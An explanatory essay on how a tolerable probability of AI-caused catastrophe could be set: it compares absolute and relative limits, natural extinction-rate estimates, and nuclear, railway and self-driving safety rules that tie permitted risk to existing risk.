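# Setting a tolerable probability of AI catastrophe: comparison with natural risk, with risks AI could reduce, and with competitors' risk

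## What a limit on AI catastrophe risk is measured against

A probability limit sets the highest acceptable probability that an activity will cause a stated harm. Regulators in dangerous industries have used such limits for decades. US aviation authorities say that a failure preventing continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung cite both examples and ask whether developers of the most advanced AI systems ("frontier AI") need similar limits.

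Some AI researchers think that a sufficiently advanced system could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans. If that is possible, anyone who builds or releases such a system accepts some probability of it, whether or not they write that probability down. Koessler and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a company that deploys a model could be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Writing down a limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide later that an unwelcome estimate is acceptable.

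A limit on the probability of AI catastrophe can be absolute or relative. An absolute limit is a fixed ceiling. A relative limit is a ceiling set by comparison with another risk, such as human extinction from natural causes or catastrophe caused by a competitor's system. The two can give the same figure, but if the comparison risk doubles, only the relative limit doubles with it.

### A setting where someone must write down the number

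*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches in which it is hard to avoid setting a numerical limit on risk. A "guaranteed safe" system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification. It can produce a formal proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that the system violates it.

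One example is an AI agent that screens requests to synthesise DNA. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification requires the agent to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxins and to accept useful ones. For each sequence, the agent has to establish that the risk of a harmful application is below a conservative bound, which somebody has to choose. If the bound is too high, dangerous orders get through, but if it is zero, the agent would presumably reject a good deal of ordinary medical research.

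Even if the limit for extinction were set at zero, a formal proof could show that a system meets it only relative to a world model, which may be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues show that a system that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is about 90%, which is a poor guarantee if the other 10% could include extinction.

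Some probability of failure remains, so the designers need to know how much to allow. Dalrymple and colleagues don't propose a figure, but they say the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled through collective deliberation. They also permit counterfactual tests, which could compare the world with the system to the world without it.

### Risk limits and capability thresholds

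Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer must add safeguards before going further. A risk limit, as Koessler and colleagues use the term, instead caps the likelihood and severity of harm.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed the company's Astra model as having reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing it at every stage. This classification describes Astra's capability, but the probability of harm also depends on who gets access, how many of those people want to do damage, how well the safeguards hold and how prepared the targets are.

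Koessler and colleagues (2024) consider risk limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to use. Past AI incidents supply little data, so estimates of catastrophic risk rely on modelling and expert judgment, and a company facing a strict numerical limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues recommend defining risk limits, using them to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the thresholds. Estimation is still the weak point. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts and sets out open questions about how to do rigorous quantitative risk modelling for advanced AI.

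As of early December 2026, no regulator or frontier developer appears to have adopted a numerical limit on the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, though company policies change often and a recent revision could be an exception. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviewed the field in February and found that developers most often express acceptable risk through capability thresholds.

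The European Union comes closest to requiring a limit. Developers who sign its Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, commit to specifying criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to proceed, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The criteria must be measurable and set in advance. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they are based on model capabilities and that each company chooses for itself how much risk is acceptable.

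Company documents are even vaguer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deployment of a highly capable model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, found no numerical thresholds in the criteria that Anthropic uses to judge its safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, does quantify the severity of what it calls systemic risks. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the cut-off as a single incident in which a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. A risk limit would also need to state the highest acceptable probability of such an incident, which this cut-off does not.

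### What counts as a catastrophe

People use the word "catastrophe" for both fifty deaths and human extinction, so anyone setting a limit on the probability of catastrophe has to say which event it covers.

The outcome to avoid is premature human extinction. Humanity will go extinct at some point whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

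Existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Greaves's examples of the second kind include a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, and an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Humans survive in both. A 1% limit on existential catastrophe is therefore stricter than a 1% limit on extinction, because it covers more outcomes. Extinction is easier to use in calculations, since people living under a new world dictatorship could not be certain that it was permanent, and so could not be certain whether an existential catastrophe had happened.

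A limit also depends on how broadly the event is defined. US regulators of rocket launches used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which, as Koessler and colleagues note, barely changed the total. Likewise, a limit on extinction through, say, an AI-designed pathogen would have to be lower than a limit on extinction through AI by any route.

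### Yearly rates and one-off risks

The aviation limit is per flight-hour and the nuclear limit is per plant-year. A limit stated only as "1%" has no unit of time, so comparing it with a rate requires a calculation.

The hazard rate, h, is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose h is a constant yearly rate, and cut a period of T years into n short steps. The chance of disaster in each step is about hT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is about (1 − hT/n)^n, which has the same form as the expression for an unreliable world model. As the steps get shorter this approaches e^(−hT). The probability of a catastrophe at some point in the T years is whatever remains:

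P = 1 − e^(−hT)

When hT is small, P is very nearly hT, so ten years at 0.1% a year carry a risk of about 1%. This approximation fails over long periods. A thousand years at 0.1% a year carry a risk of about 63%, not the 100% that multiplication gives, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived until then.

The formula can also be solved for time. A one-off probability p equals the risk from T = −ln(1 − p)/h years of exposure at rate h. The last column gives T for p = 1%.

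| Yearly hazard rate | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years | Years of exposure equal to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.011% | 0.115% | 1.14% | 874 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.10% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 101 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 10 |

All of this assumes a constant rate. If h changes from year to year, the sum of the yearly rates replaces hT.

Some dangers really do behave like rates and others don't. A state risk accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. A family living on a flood plain bears a risk of this kind: every extra year in the house is another year in which the river may rise. A transition risk is a one-off risk taken in moving from one condition to another, like the risk from a general anaesthetic, which a patient takes once, on the day of the operation. The distinction appears to originate with the philosopher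 Nick Bostrom, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. (Bostrom's own name for a transition risk is "step risk".)

Natural dangers are typically state risks, which grow with the time spent exposed to them. The chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth by 2030, for example, is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029, unless somebody deflects it. Because each year in a dangerous state adds risk, the advice is to get out quickly. The EA Forum's *state vs step risk* suggests that the move to a world with advanced AI is perhaps the clearest case of a transition risk, where the danger lies in the change itself. For transition risks, there is no general presumption for or against waiting. A patient who needs surgery may do better by waiting for a more experienced surgeon, or worse if the disease is progressing.

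AI may also be a state risk, because a system that remains in use for decades could be slightly dangerous in each of those years.

### Three comparisons and a test case

People who want a relative limit can compare the risk from an AI system with three main baselines. The first is natural risk, so that the system should bring no more danger of extinction than humanity already faces from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes. The second is the risk that advanced AI might remove, on the reasoning that a risky system can be worth having if it would end larger threats such as engineered pandemics. The third is the risk from competitors. The argument for this baseline is that releasing a risky system may be acceptable if a less careful developer would otherwise release a worse one.

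An AI system with a 1% one-off chance of causing human extinction illustrates how much the choice of comparison matters. That figure isn't especially pessimistic by the standards of public debate in 2026. In September, an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware (*More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*).

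An absolute limit copied from another industry would rule out the 1% system. Everyone alive would face at least a 1% chance of death from it, which is 100 times the level that the UK nuclear regulator considers unacceptable for a whole year. Limits on large accidents are stricter. For an event that kills 1,000 people, the thresholds that Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The 1% system's risk is 10,000 times the most lenient of these thresholds, and the event would kill about eight billion people rather than 1,000.

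That may be decisive, but regulators chose those numbers for chemical transport and road tunnels, and Koessler and colleagues doubt that any other industry is comparable to AI in its potential benefits. Closing a tunnel also does not make human extinction more likely, whereas some supporters of advanced AI think going without it would. That possibility is a reason to consider relative limits.

The same 1% equals about 870 years of background risk if the background rate is 1 in 87,000 a year, a published upper estimate of the natural extinction rate based on how long humans have already survived. It equals ten years of background risk if the rate is 0.1% a year, a made-up figure for a world in which human technology has become far more dangerous than nature. Someone who believes the first rate will find the system outrageous, while someone who believes the second could find it acceptable,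 provided that it ended the background danger more than ten years before anything else would.

Even if the natural rate is agreed, converting it into a limit requires choosing a period of time, and nothing about a risk that humanity takes only once determines which period to use. If the system were allowed as much risk as nature imposes in a century, the limit would be 0.115% and the system would fail. If it were allowed a thousand years' worth, the limit would be 1.14% and the system would pass.

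## How the natural extinction rate is estimated

The figure of 1 in 87,000 a year comes from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). Nobody can measure the natural extinction rate directly, because humans have never gone extinct. Researchers could list the natural hazards, estimate how often each would kill everyone and add up the results, but the list would probably be incomplete. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and co-author of the paper, said in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore start from the fact that humans have so far survived all natural hazards, known and unknown.

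### From survival time to an upper bound

If the chance of natural extinction is μ each year, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − μ)^T. For small μ, this is almost exactly e^(−μT), the earlier survival formula with μ in place of h.

Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans existed about 200,000 years ago. If the extinction rate μ were 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million, so unless our ancestors were extremely lucky, the rate is lower. At 1 in 100,000 per year, the chance is about 14%, so surviving that long would not be surprising.

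Somebody has to decide how much luck is too much. Call the cut-off L, and reject any rate at which the chance of surviving this long is below L. Setting e^(−μT) equal to L gives the highest rate that escapes rejection:

μ = −ln(L)/T

With L at 1 in 10 and T at 200,000 years, μ is 2.30/200,000, or 1 in 87,000 a year. With L at 1 in a million, μ is 13.8/200,000, or 1 in 14,000 a year. Strictly, the paper compares each likelihood with the likelihood of a rate of 1 in 100 million a year, but survival is 99.8% likely at that rate, so the comparison barely changes the result. A longer track record lowers the upper bound on μ at either cut-off.

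| Start of the track record | Length in years | Highest yearly rate, cut-off 1 in 10 | Highest yearly rate, cut-off 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

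The 1-in-10 cut-off means that if the yearly extinction rate were exactly 1 in 87,000, humans would have had a 10% chance of lasting this long. It doesn't by itself imply a 90% chance that the true rate is below 1 in 87,000. That probability also depends on a prior, a judgment about how likely each rate was before anyone looked at the track record. A prior that treats all yearly rates as equally likely gives 90%, and one that favours low rates gives more.

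The bound from the genus *Homo* is about ten times tighter, but it applies to the extinction of the whole genus. The genus survived for two million years while most of its species, including *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, died out. A group of several species is harder to wipe out than one species, so 1 in 870,000 may be too low a bound for *Homo sapiens* alone.

If the extinction rate varied, the same calculation still limits its average over the period, so the assumption of a constant rate is not crucial. The argument does depend on natural hazards being no more dangerous to people now than they were to our ancestors, which seems a safe assumption for asteroids and volcanoes. Ord pointed out to Wiblin and colleagues that humans spent about 130,000 of the past 200,000 years on one continent, whereas they now live on several and grow many more kinds of crop.

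### Only survivors can look back

If humans lived on thousands of planets with a high rate of natural extinction, nearly all of these populations would be gone after 200,000 years. The few that remained would look back on an unbroken record of survival and wrongly conclude that they lived in a safe universe. This is an observation selection effect, in which people can observe only histories that allowed them to exist, so their sample is biased.

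*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) considers catastrophes in the history of life on Earth and concludes that selection effects either prevent or heavily skew any inference from the past record.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues try to measure how large the skew could be. They assume that humans had to develop language, writing, science or all of these before anyone could study the track record, a step they call "observerhood". They then replace the unconditional chance of surviving T years with the chance given that humans lasted long enough to become observers. How much this changes the bound depends on how observerhood comes about.

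In their simplest model, observerhood arrives by chance at a constant rate θ per year, and the likelihood becomes

((θ + μ)/θ) e^(−μT) − (μ/θ) e^(−(μ + θ)T)

When observers tend to appear quickly, θ is large and the expression returns to e^(−μT), so there is no bias. As θ falls towards zero, the expression approaches (1 + μT)e^(−μT). At a rate of 1 in 87,000, this change raises the likelihood from 10% to 33%. With the same 1-in-10 cut-off, the bound becomes roughly 1 in 50,000, while the stricter bound moves only from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000. The bounds therefore change by less than a factor of two, even if observers would normally take billions of years to appear.

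A long record is still evidence against a high extinction rate even if observers usually develop slowly, because under a high rate the populations that produce observers are mostly those that do so quickly. Suppose observers typically take a million years to appear and extinction typically comes after a thousand. Almost no population produces observers, and those that do take about a thousand years on average, because slower ones usually die out first. Their observers would look back on a short history, so people who look back on 200,000 years still have reason to doubt that the extinction rate is high.

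The argument fails if early observers are impossible. Suppose observers can appear only after a species has survived for a fixed time τ. Every observer's species must then have survived at least τ years, so those years are no evidence about the extinction rate, and the likelihood is e^(−μ(T − τ)). If τ is 190,000 years, only the last 10,000 count, and the 1-in-10 bound weakens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 4,300.

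Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find it implausible that observers need a fixed time to appear. At an annual extinction rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving the necessary 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million. (The paper gives 1 in 200 million, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) They argue that anyone who takes such an unlikely survival seriously should also allow a tiny chance that observers appear early, which is enough to restore most of the evidence.

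Less extreme models run into a similar problem. If humans had to pass through a series of chance steps before becoming observers, it would take about 16 steps to make a 200,000-year record typical at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000. The chance of finishing those steps within 100,000 years would then be below 0.02%. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" argues against being so confident that observers couldn't have appeared that early, and some archaeological evidence supports this. Modern behaviour such as symbolic art became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but parts of Africa have evidence of artwork and advanced tools from as early as 164,000 years ago.

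This is suggestive, though people who could make art were still far from being able to date fossils. If farming had to wait for the warm, stable climate of the past 12,000 years or so, then something outside human culture delayed the appearance of observers, and the fixed-time model seems less implausible. But farming didn't begin during an earlier warm period, which started about 130,000 years ago, so it's hard to say how much weight to give the climate. Evidence that doesn't depend on human survival would be better.

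### Other species and known hazards

Mammal fossils provide some evidence, because people can count them whether or not the species lasted. The highest median rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species; other estimates are far lower. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate of 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century, or 1 in 500,000 a year. All of these rates are well below 1 in 87,000 a year.

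Our closer relatives survived for somewhat less time than typical mammals, but the bound still holds for them. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median survival time for hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Some of these species probably died out because of *Homo sapiens* rather than from natural causes.

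Known natural disasters capable of killing everyone happen less often than once in 87,000 years, which is consistent with the bound. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit about every 6 million years. Flood basalts, enormous lava flows that geologists link to several mass extinctions, occur every 20 to 30 million years. Counting 18 mass extinctions over 541 million years gives an average of one every 30 million years.

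By one estimate, supervolcanoes produce eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres every 17,000 years. That is more often than the bound would permit if each eruption caused extinction, which they clearly don't. The largest of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Most great apes show no population crash around that time, which counts against the idea that humans survived only through extraordinary luck. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report that volcanologists remain sceptical that any single eruption could cause human extinction.

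### Dating planets instead of people

Some conceivable disasters would destroy the whole planet and so leave no fossils. The physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom considered these in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). They accept that the Earth's survival for about four billion years is weak evidence that such disasters are rare, because even if our region of space were typically sterilised every 10,000 years, we would still find ourselves on a planet that had escaped.

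Tegmark and Bostrom get around this problem by using the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilising catastrophes strike each region of space at random, on average once every τ years, the chance that a region is still untouched at time t is e^(−t/τ). Multiplying the rate at which habitable planets formed at each date by this factor gives the distribution of formation dates that observers should expect to find. When τ is short, nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. If τ were 1.1 billion years, only 0.1% of observers would find themselves on a planet that formed as late as ours or later. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less often than about once every billion years.

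In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the physicist Adrian Kent objected that the factor e^(−t/τ) counts risk from the Big Bang, as if a catastrophe such as an asteroid impact could destroy a planet before it existed. If planets face a constant risk only after they form, the Earth's formation date can't be used to estimate the size of that risk.

Kent is right about most hazards, and Tegmark and Bostrom thank him in the extended version of their paper for spotting loopholes. They rely on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay, a speculative process in which space drops to a lower energy state and the destruction spreads at the speed of light. Vacuum decay would destroy a region whether or not a planet had formed there yet. For disasters that turn planets into black holes or exotic matter, they point to the other planets in the solar system, which have been there for 4.6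 billion years. Astronomers can measure the frequency of impacts and exploding stars directly.

The result is reassuring about events that permanently sterilise a planet, but it covers only those events, so it can't replace the bound of 1 in 87,000. An eruption that killed every human but left other animals alive would not count.

### From an upper bound to a best estimate

An upper bound is the highest rate consistent with the evidence, and the true rate could be far lower. Engineers often prefer upper bounds because overestimating a danger leads them to build something stronger. But if a regulator sets the limit on AI risk equal to the natural risk, overestimating the natural risk makes the limit too lenient.

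Ord has given several upper bounds on natural risk, all based on the same record of about 2,000 centuries. They differ in how lucky humanity would have had to be to survive that long at each rate. *Summary of The Precipice*, a forum post about Ord's 2020 book, reports extreme confidence that the risk is below 0.34% per century and a best guess that it is below 0.05%. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that the risk should be lower than about 1 in 1,000 per century, and told Wiblin and colleagues that it was less than 1 in 2,000. The figure in the last row of the table, 1 in 10,000 per century, is instead Ord's best guess at the actual rate, as he explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

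| Natural risk per century | Chance of surviving 2,000 centuries | Years of natural risk equal to a one-off 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69% (1 in 14,000 a year) | 1 in a million | 145 |
| 0.34% | about 1 in 900 | 295 |
| 0.115% (1 in 87,000 a year) | 10% | 870 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 1,000 |
| 0.05% | 37% | 2,000 |
| 0.01% (Ord's best guess) | 82% | 10,000 |

If Ord's best guess is right, then, the 1% AI system carries as much risk as nature imposes in about 10,000 years, not 870.

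Two methods lead to that best guess, and neither is very firm. One uses the lifespan of species. A species that lasts about a million years on average faces an extinction risk of about 1 in a million per year, or 1 in 10,000 per century. But species also disappear by losing out to competitors or gradually evolving into something else, and humans needn't worry much about either. If only mass extinctions threaten a species as widespread as ours, the risk falls to about 1 in a million per century, according to *Summary of The Precipice*.

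The other method adds up the risks from individual hazards. For the next hundred years, Wiblin and colleagues take from Ord's book a risk of 1 in 10,000 from supervolcanoes, 1 in a million from asteroids and comets, and 1 in a billion from exploding stars. Supervolcanoes account for almost all of the total. Ord puts the chance of a supervolcanic eruption this century at about 1 in 200, so 1 in 10,000 implies that roughly 2% of such eruptions would be existential catastrophes. That 2% is a judgment, and Ord offers these numbers only as orders of magnitude. They also include the permanent collapse of civilisation, which accounts for most of the volcanic risk, so the figure for extinction alone should be lower.

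### Natural hazards in a connected world

Humanity's past survival puts an upper bound on a natural risk only if that risk has stayed constant or declined. People have made some natural hazards more dangerous. A small asteroid could explode over a country that mistakes it for a nuclear attack and retaliates. Solar storms did no harm to hunter-gatherers but can now damage power grids. Mani, Erwin and Johnson argue in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that the risk from eruptions and impacts has grown with the complexity of societies. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a similar objection from the researcher Seth Baum, who thinks the bound of 1 in 870,000 ignores the fragility of modern civilisation.

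The complaint is strongest for collapse. Civilisation has existed for only about 10,000 years, so with the 1-in-10 cut-off its survival rules out only rates of collapse above about 1 in 4,300 a year. Anyone who wants a natural baseline for existential catastrophe, rather than extinction, can't simply use the 200,000-year figure.

Pandemics are the hardest hazard to classify. A disease that killed every member of an isolated band 100,000 years ago might have spread no further and left no trace, but today travellers could carry it to every continent within days. *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk* (Manheim, 2018) argues that earlier analyses neglected selection bias in the historical record and changes in the risk over time, so the chance of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than those analyses suggest.

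Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede that a natural disease could spread much further now than it once would have, but they think the bound still gives partial information. Anyone who claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must explain how modern conditions multiplied the old risk by at least 14, using the bound of 1 in 14,000, or by at least 870, using the bound of 1 in 870,000. If modern conditions have more than doubled a risk, most of that risk is human-made.

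For natural pandemics, the biology is more reassuring than the track record. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural disease could do that. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he leaves pandemics out of the natural category because the survival argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to them. Travel has made people more vulnerable, while medicine and wider settlement have made them less so, and he isn't sure what the net effect is. His estimate for natural pandemics is also 1 in 10,000 per century, so including them would roughly double his figure for natural risk.

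## Safety rules that tie permitted risk to existing risk

Capping AI risk at the natural extinction rate would extend to AI a method that regulators of reactors, railways and cars have long used. They set limits by comparison with risks that people already face. Some compare a new hazard with existing death rates, and others compare it with the system it would replace.

### Limits based on background mortality

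In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Until then, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor had decided whether plants posed "undue risk" without quantifying the remaining risk. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the NRC published in August 2025, two official inquiries into the accident told the agency to spell out its objectives. The NRC adopted two numerical goals in 1986.

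One goal is to keep the average risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for people who live within a mile of a plant, at or below 0.1% of the risk Americans generally face from all other accidents. The other is to keep the risk of fatal cancer from the plant, for people within 10 miles, at or below 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts these percentages to 5 in 10 million per plant-year for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer. Dividing by 0.1% gives the background rates, about 1 in 2,000 a year for accidental death and 1 in 500 for fatal cancer.

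The NRC chose 0.1% so that people near a plant would have no special cause for concern. Many industry commenters had wanted 1%. The agency added that a risk above 0.1% wouldn't necessarily be significant, so the figure is closer to a comfortable level of risk than to an intolerable one.

Calculating a neighbour's risk of death for every plant is laborious, so NRC staff mostly work with events that could lead to a death, using benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radiation. If such a release gave the average person within a mile a 5% chance of early death, that person's yearly risk would be 5% of 1 in 100,000, which equals the 5 in 10 million that the goal allows. Koessler and colleagues similarly advise AI developers to set a risk limit and then rely on capability thresholds derived from it.

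European railway engineers have a similar rule called minimum endogenous mortality. It starts from the lowest death rate of any age group in rich countries, that of children aged roughly 5 to 15. The railway standard EN 50126 put this rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new transport system should not add noticeably to it. In the usual calculation, a person may be exposed to about 20 technical systems at once, so each system may add a twentieth of the rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Together, 20 systems using their full allowance would double the children's death rate.

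The 1% AI system fails both rules by a wide margin. The last column below shows how many years of the risk permitted by each rule would add up to a total risk of 1% to one person.

| Rule | Background rate | Permitted share | Permitted yearly risk to one person | Years of permitted risk equal to a one-off 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC goal, early death | 1 in 2,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 2 million | 20,000 |
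| NRC goal, fatal cancer | 1 in 500 | 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 1 in 5,000 | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |

### Limits based on the system being replaced

The French railway rule GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, and doesn't base its limit on general mortality statistics. If passengers on the old line die at a rate of two per billion kilometres travelled, the rate on the new line must be no higher. Because "globally" refers to overall safety, designers can accept more accidents on platforms if they prevent enough collisions. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists both GAMAB and minimum endogenous mortality among the criteria that engineers of automated vehicles could borrow from other industries.

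European railway law applies the same idea to whole countries. An EU decision published on EUR-Lex bases the first common safety targets on the existing safety performance of each member state's railways, so that safety does not get worse in any of them. A country with a poor safety record therefore starts with a more lenient target.

In its nuclear goals, the NRC sets the 0.1% figures and also says that the risk to society from nuclear plants should be comparable to or less than the risk from competing ways of generating electricity. The agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had already estimated in 1980 that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. For the same output, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant, which was the bottom of the range for coal, with a goal of fewer than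 two.

In June 2017, an ethics commission set up by the German government concluded that automated driving is justifiable only if it promises to reduce harm compared with human driving. The commission called this a positive balance of risks. It became a common criterion for deploying self-driving cars, although *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that no criterion is universally accepted.

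A rule that self-driving cars must be "safer than a human" has to specify which drivers and driving conditions to compare them with. The average driver is sometimes drunk or exhausted, so a comparison with unimpaired drivers is stricter. National statistics include icy mountain roads, so they set too lenient a standard for a car that only drives around a sunny suburb. A car could also reduce total deaths while killing more pedestrians. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that the UN and EU rules both use human driving as the baseline, but only the EU rule ties the comparison to the conditions in which the car will operate. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that an influential set of industry definitions gives developers too much say in what counts as acceptable.

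Even with an agreed baseline, showing that a self-driving car is safer takes a great deal of driving. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how much. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower, a fleet must drive −ln(0.05)/(1.09 per 100 million) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the same method for human survival, with years in place of miles.

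### Whether people accept the risks they live with

All these rules assume that an existing level of risk is evidence of what level is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, gave the classic argument for this in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). Starr reasoned that over many years a society arrives by trial and error at a rough balance between the risks and benefits of its technologies, so past accident statistics show which trade-offs people will accept.

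Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with the money people spent on an activity or earned from it. People seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as living near a power station. Accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit. Starr fitted this curve to a handful of activities such as driving, flying and hunting. It would allow a technology with ten times the benefit to carry 1,000 times the risk, but it's hard to see why it should apply to advanced AI, which could kill everyone. Nearly everyone exposed to that risk would also be exposed involuntarily, so Starr's own findings imply a much lower limit.

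Starr later applied this thinking to reactors. NRC describes a 1981 proposal with an upper bound of a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per person per year, comparable to the risks of routine living, and a design target of about a hundredth of the minimal risk everyone faces from natural hazards. The two figures differ by a factor of at least 1,000, though both are based on risks that people already bear.

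In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues challenged this inference. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their spouses to judge 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally considered current risks too high, and saw little relation between an activity's risk and its benefit. But they judged higher levels of risk acceptable for more beneficial activities. So they seemed to want the sort of trade-off Starr described, but didn't think current risks reflected it.

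Seventy-six people from one group in Oregon can't represent a whole society, but the logical point doesn't depend on the sample. People may put up with a risk because they don't know about it, can't afford to avoid it or have no power to change it. In a later book, *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff and colleagues argued that, strictly speaking, people accept options rather than risks, and each option comes with some risk, some benefits and some alternatives. A person who drives to work on a dangerous road because there is no train hasn't agreed that the road is safe enough, and might refuse the same risk if a railway opened.

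That objection weakens limits based on background mortality more than limits based on replacement. Under GAMAB, replacing old trains with new ones that bring the same benefits and kill fewer people is an improvement even if no one approved of the old ones.

### When the background changes

A limit set at 0.1% of the risk of accidental death should change whenever that risk does. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted about 227,000 accidental deaths in the US in 2022, or 68 per 100,000 people, while the NRC's figure implies 50 per 100,000. Recalculating the goal would raise the permitted risk of early death from 5 to about 6.8 in 10 million. Reactors could then pose about a third more risk to people living nearby, in large part because more Americans were dying from overdoses of drugs such as fentanyl. In much of Western Europe, by contrast, the death rate of schoolchildren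 has fallen to about 1 in 10,000 or lower, so recalculating the railway limit would at least halve it.

Regulators and engineers still apply the nuclear goals through figures derived from mortality in the 1980s, so a limit that began as relative is now effectively absolute. This avoids the fentanyl problem, but the stated justification, a comparison with other dangers in people's lives, is about 40 years out of date. Anyone who wrote a relative limit for AI would also have to say whether the baseline moves or stays fixed at a certain date.

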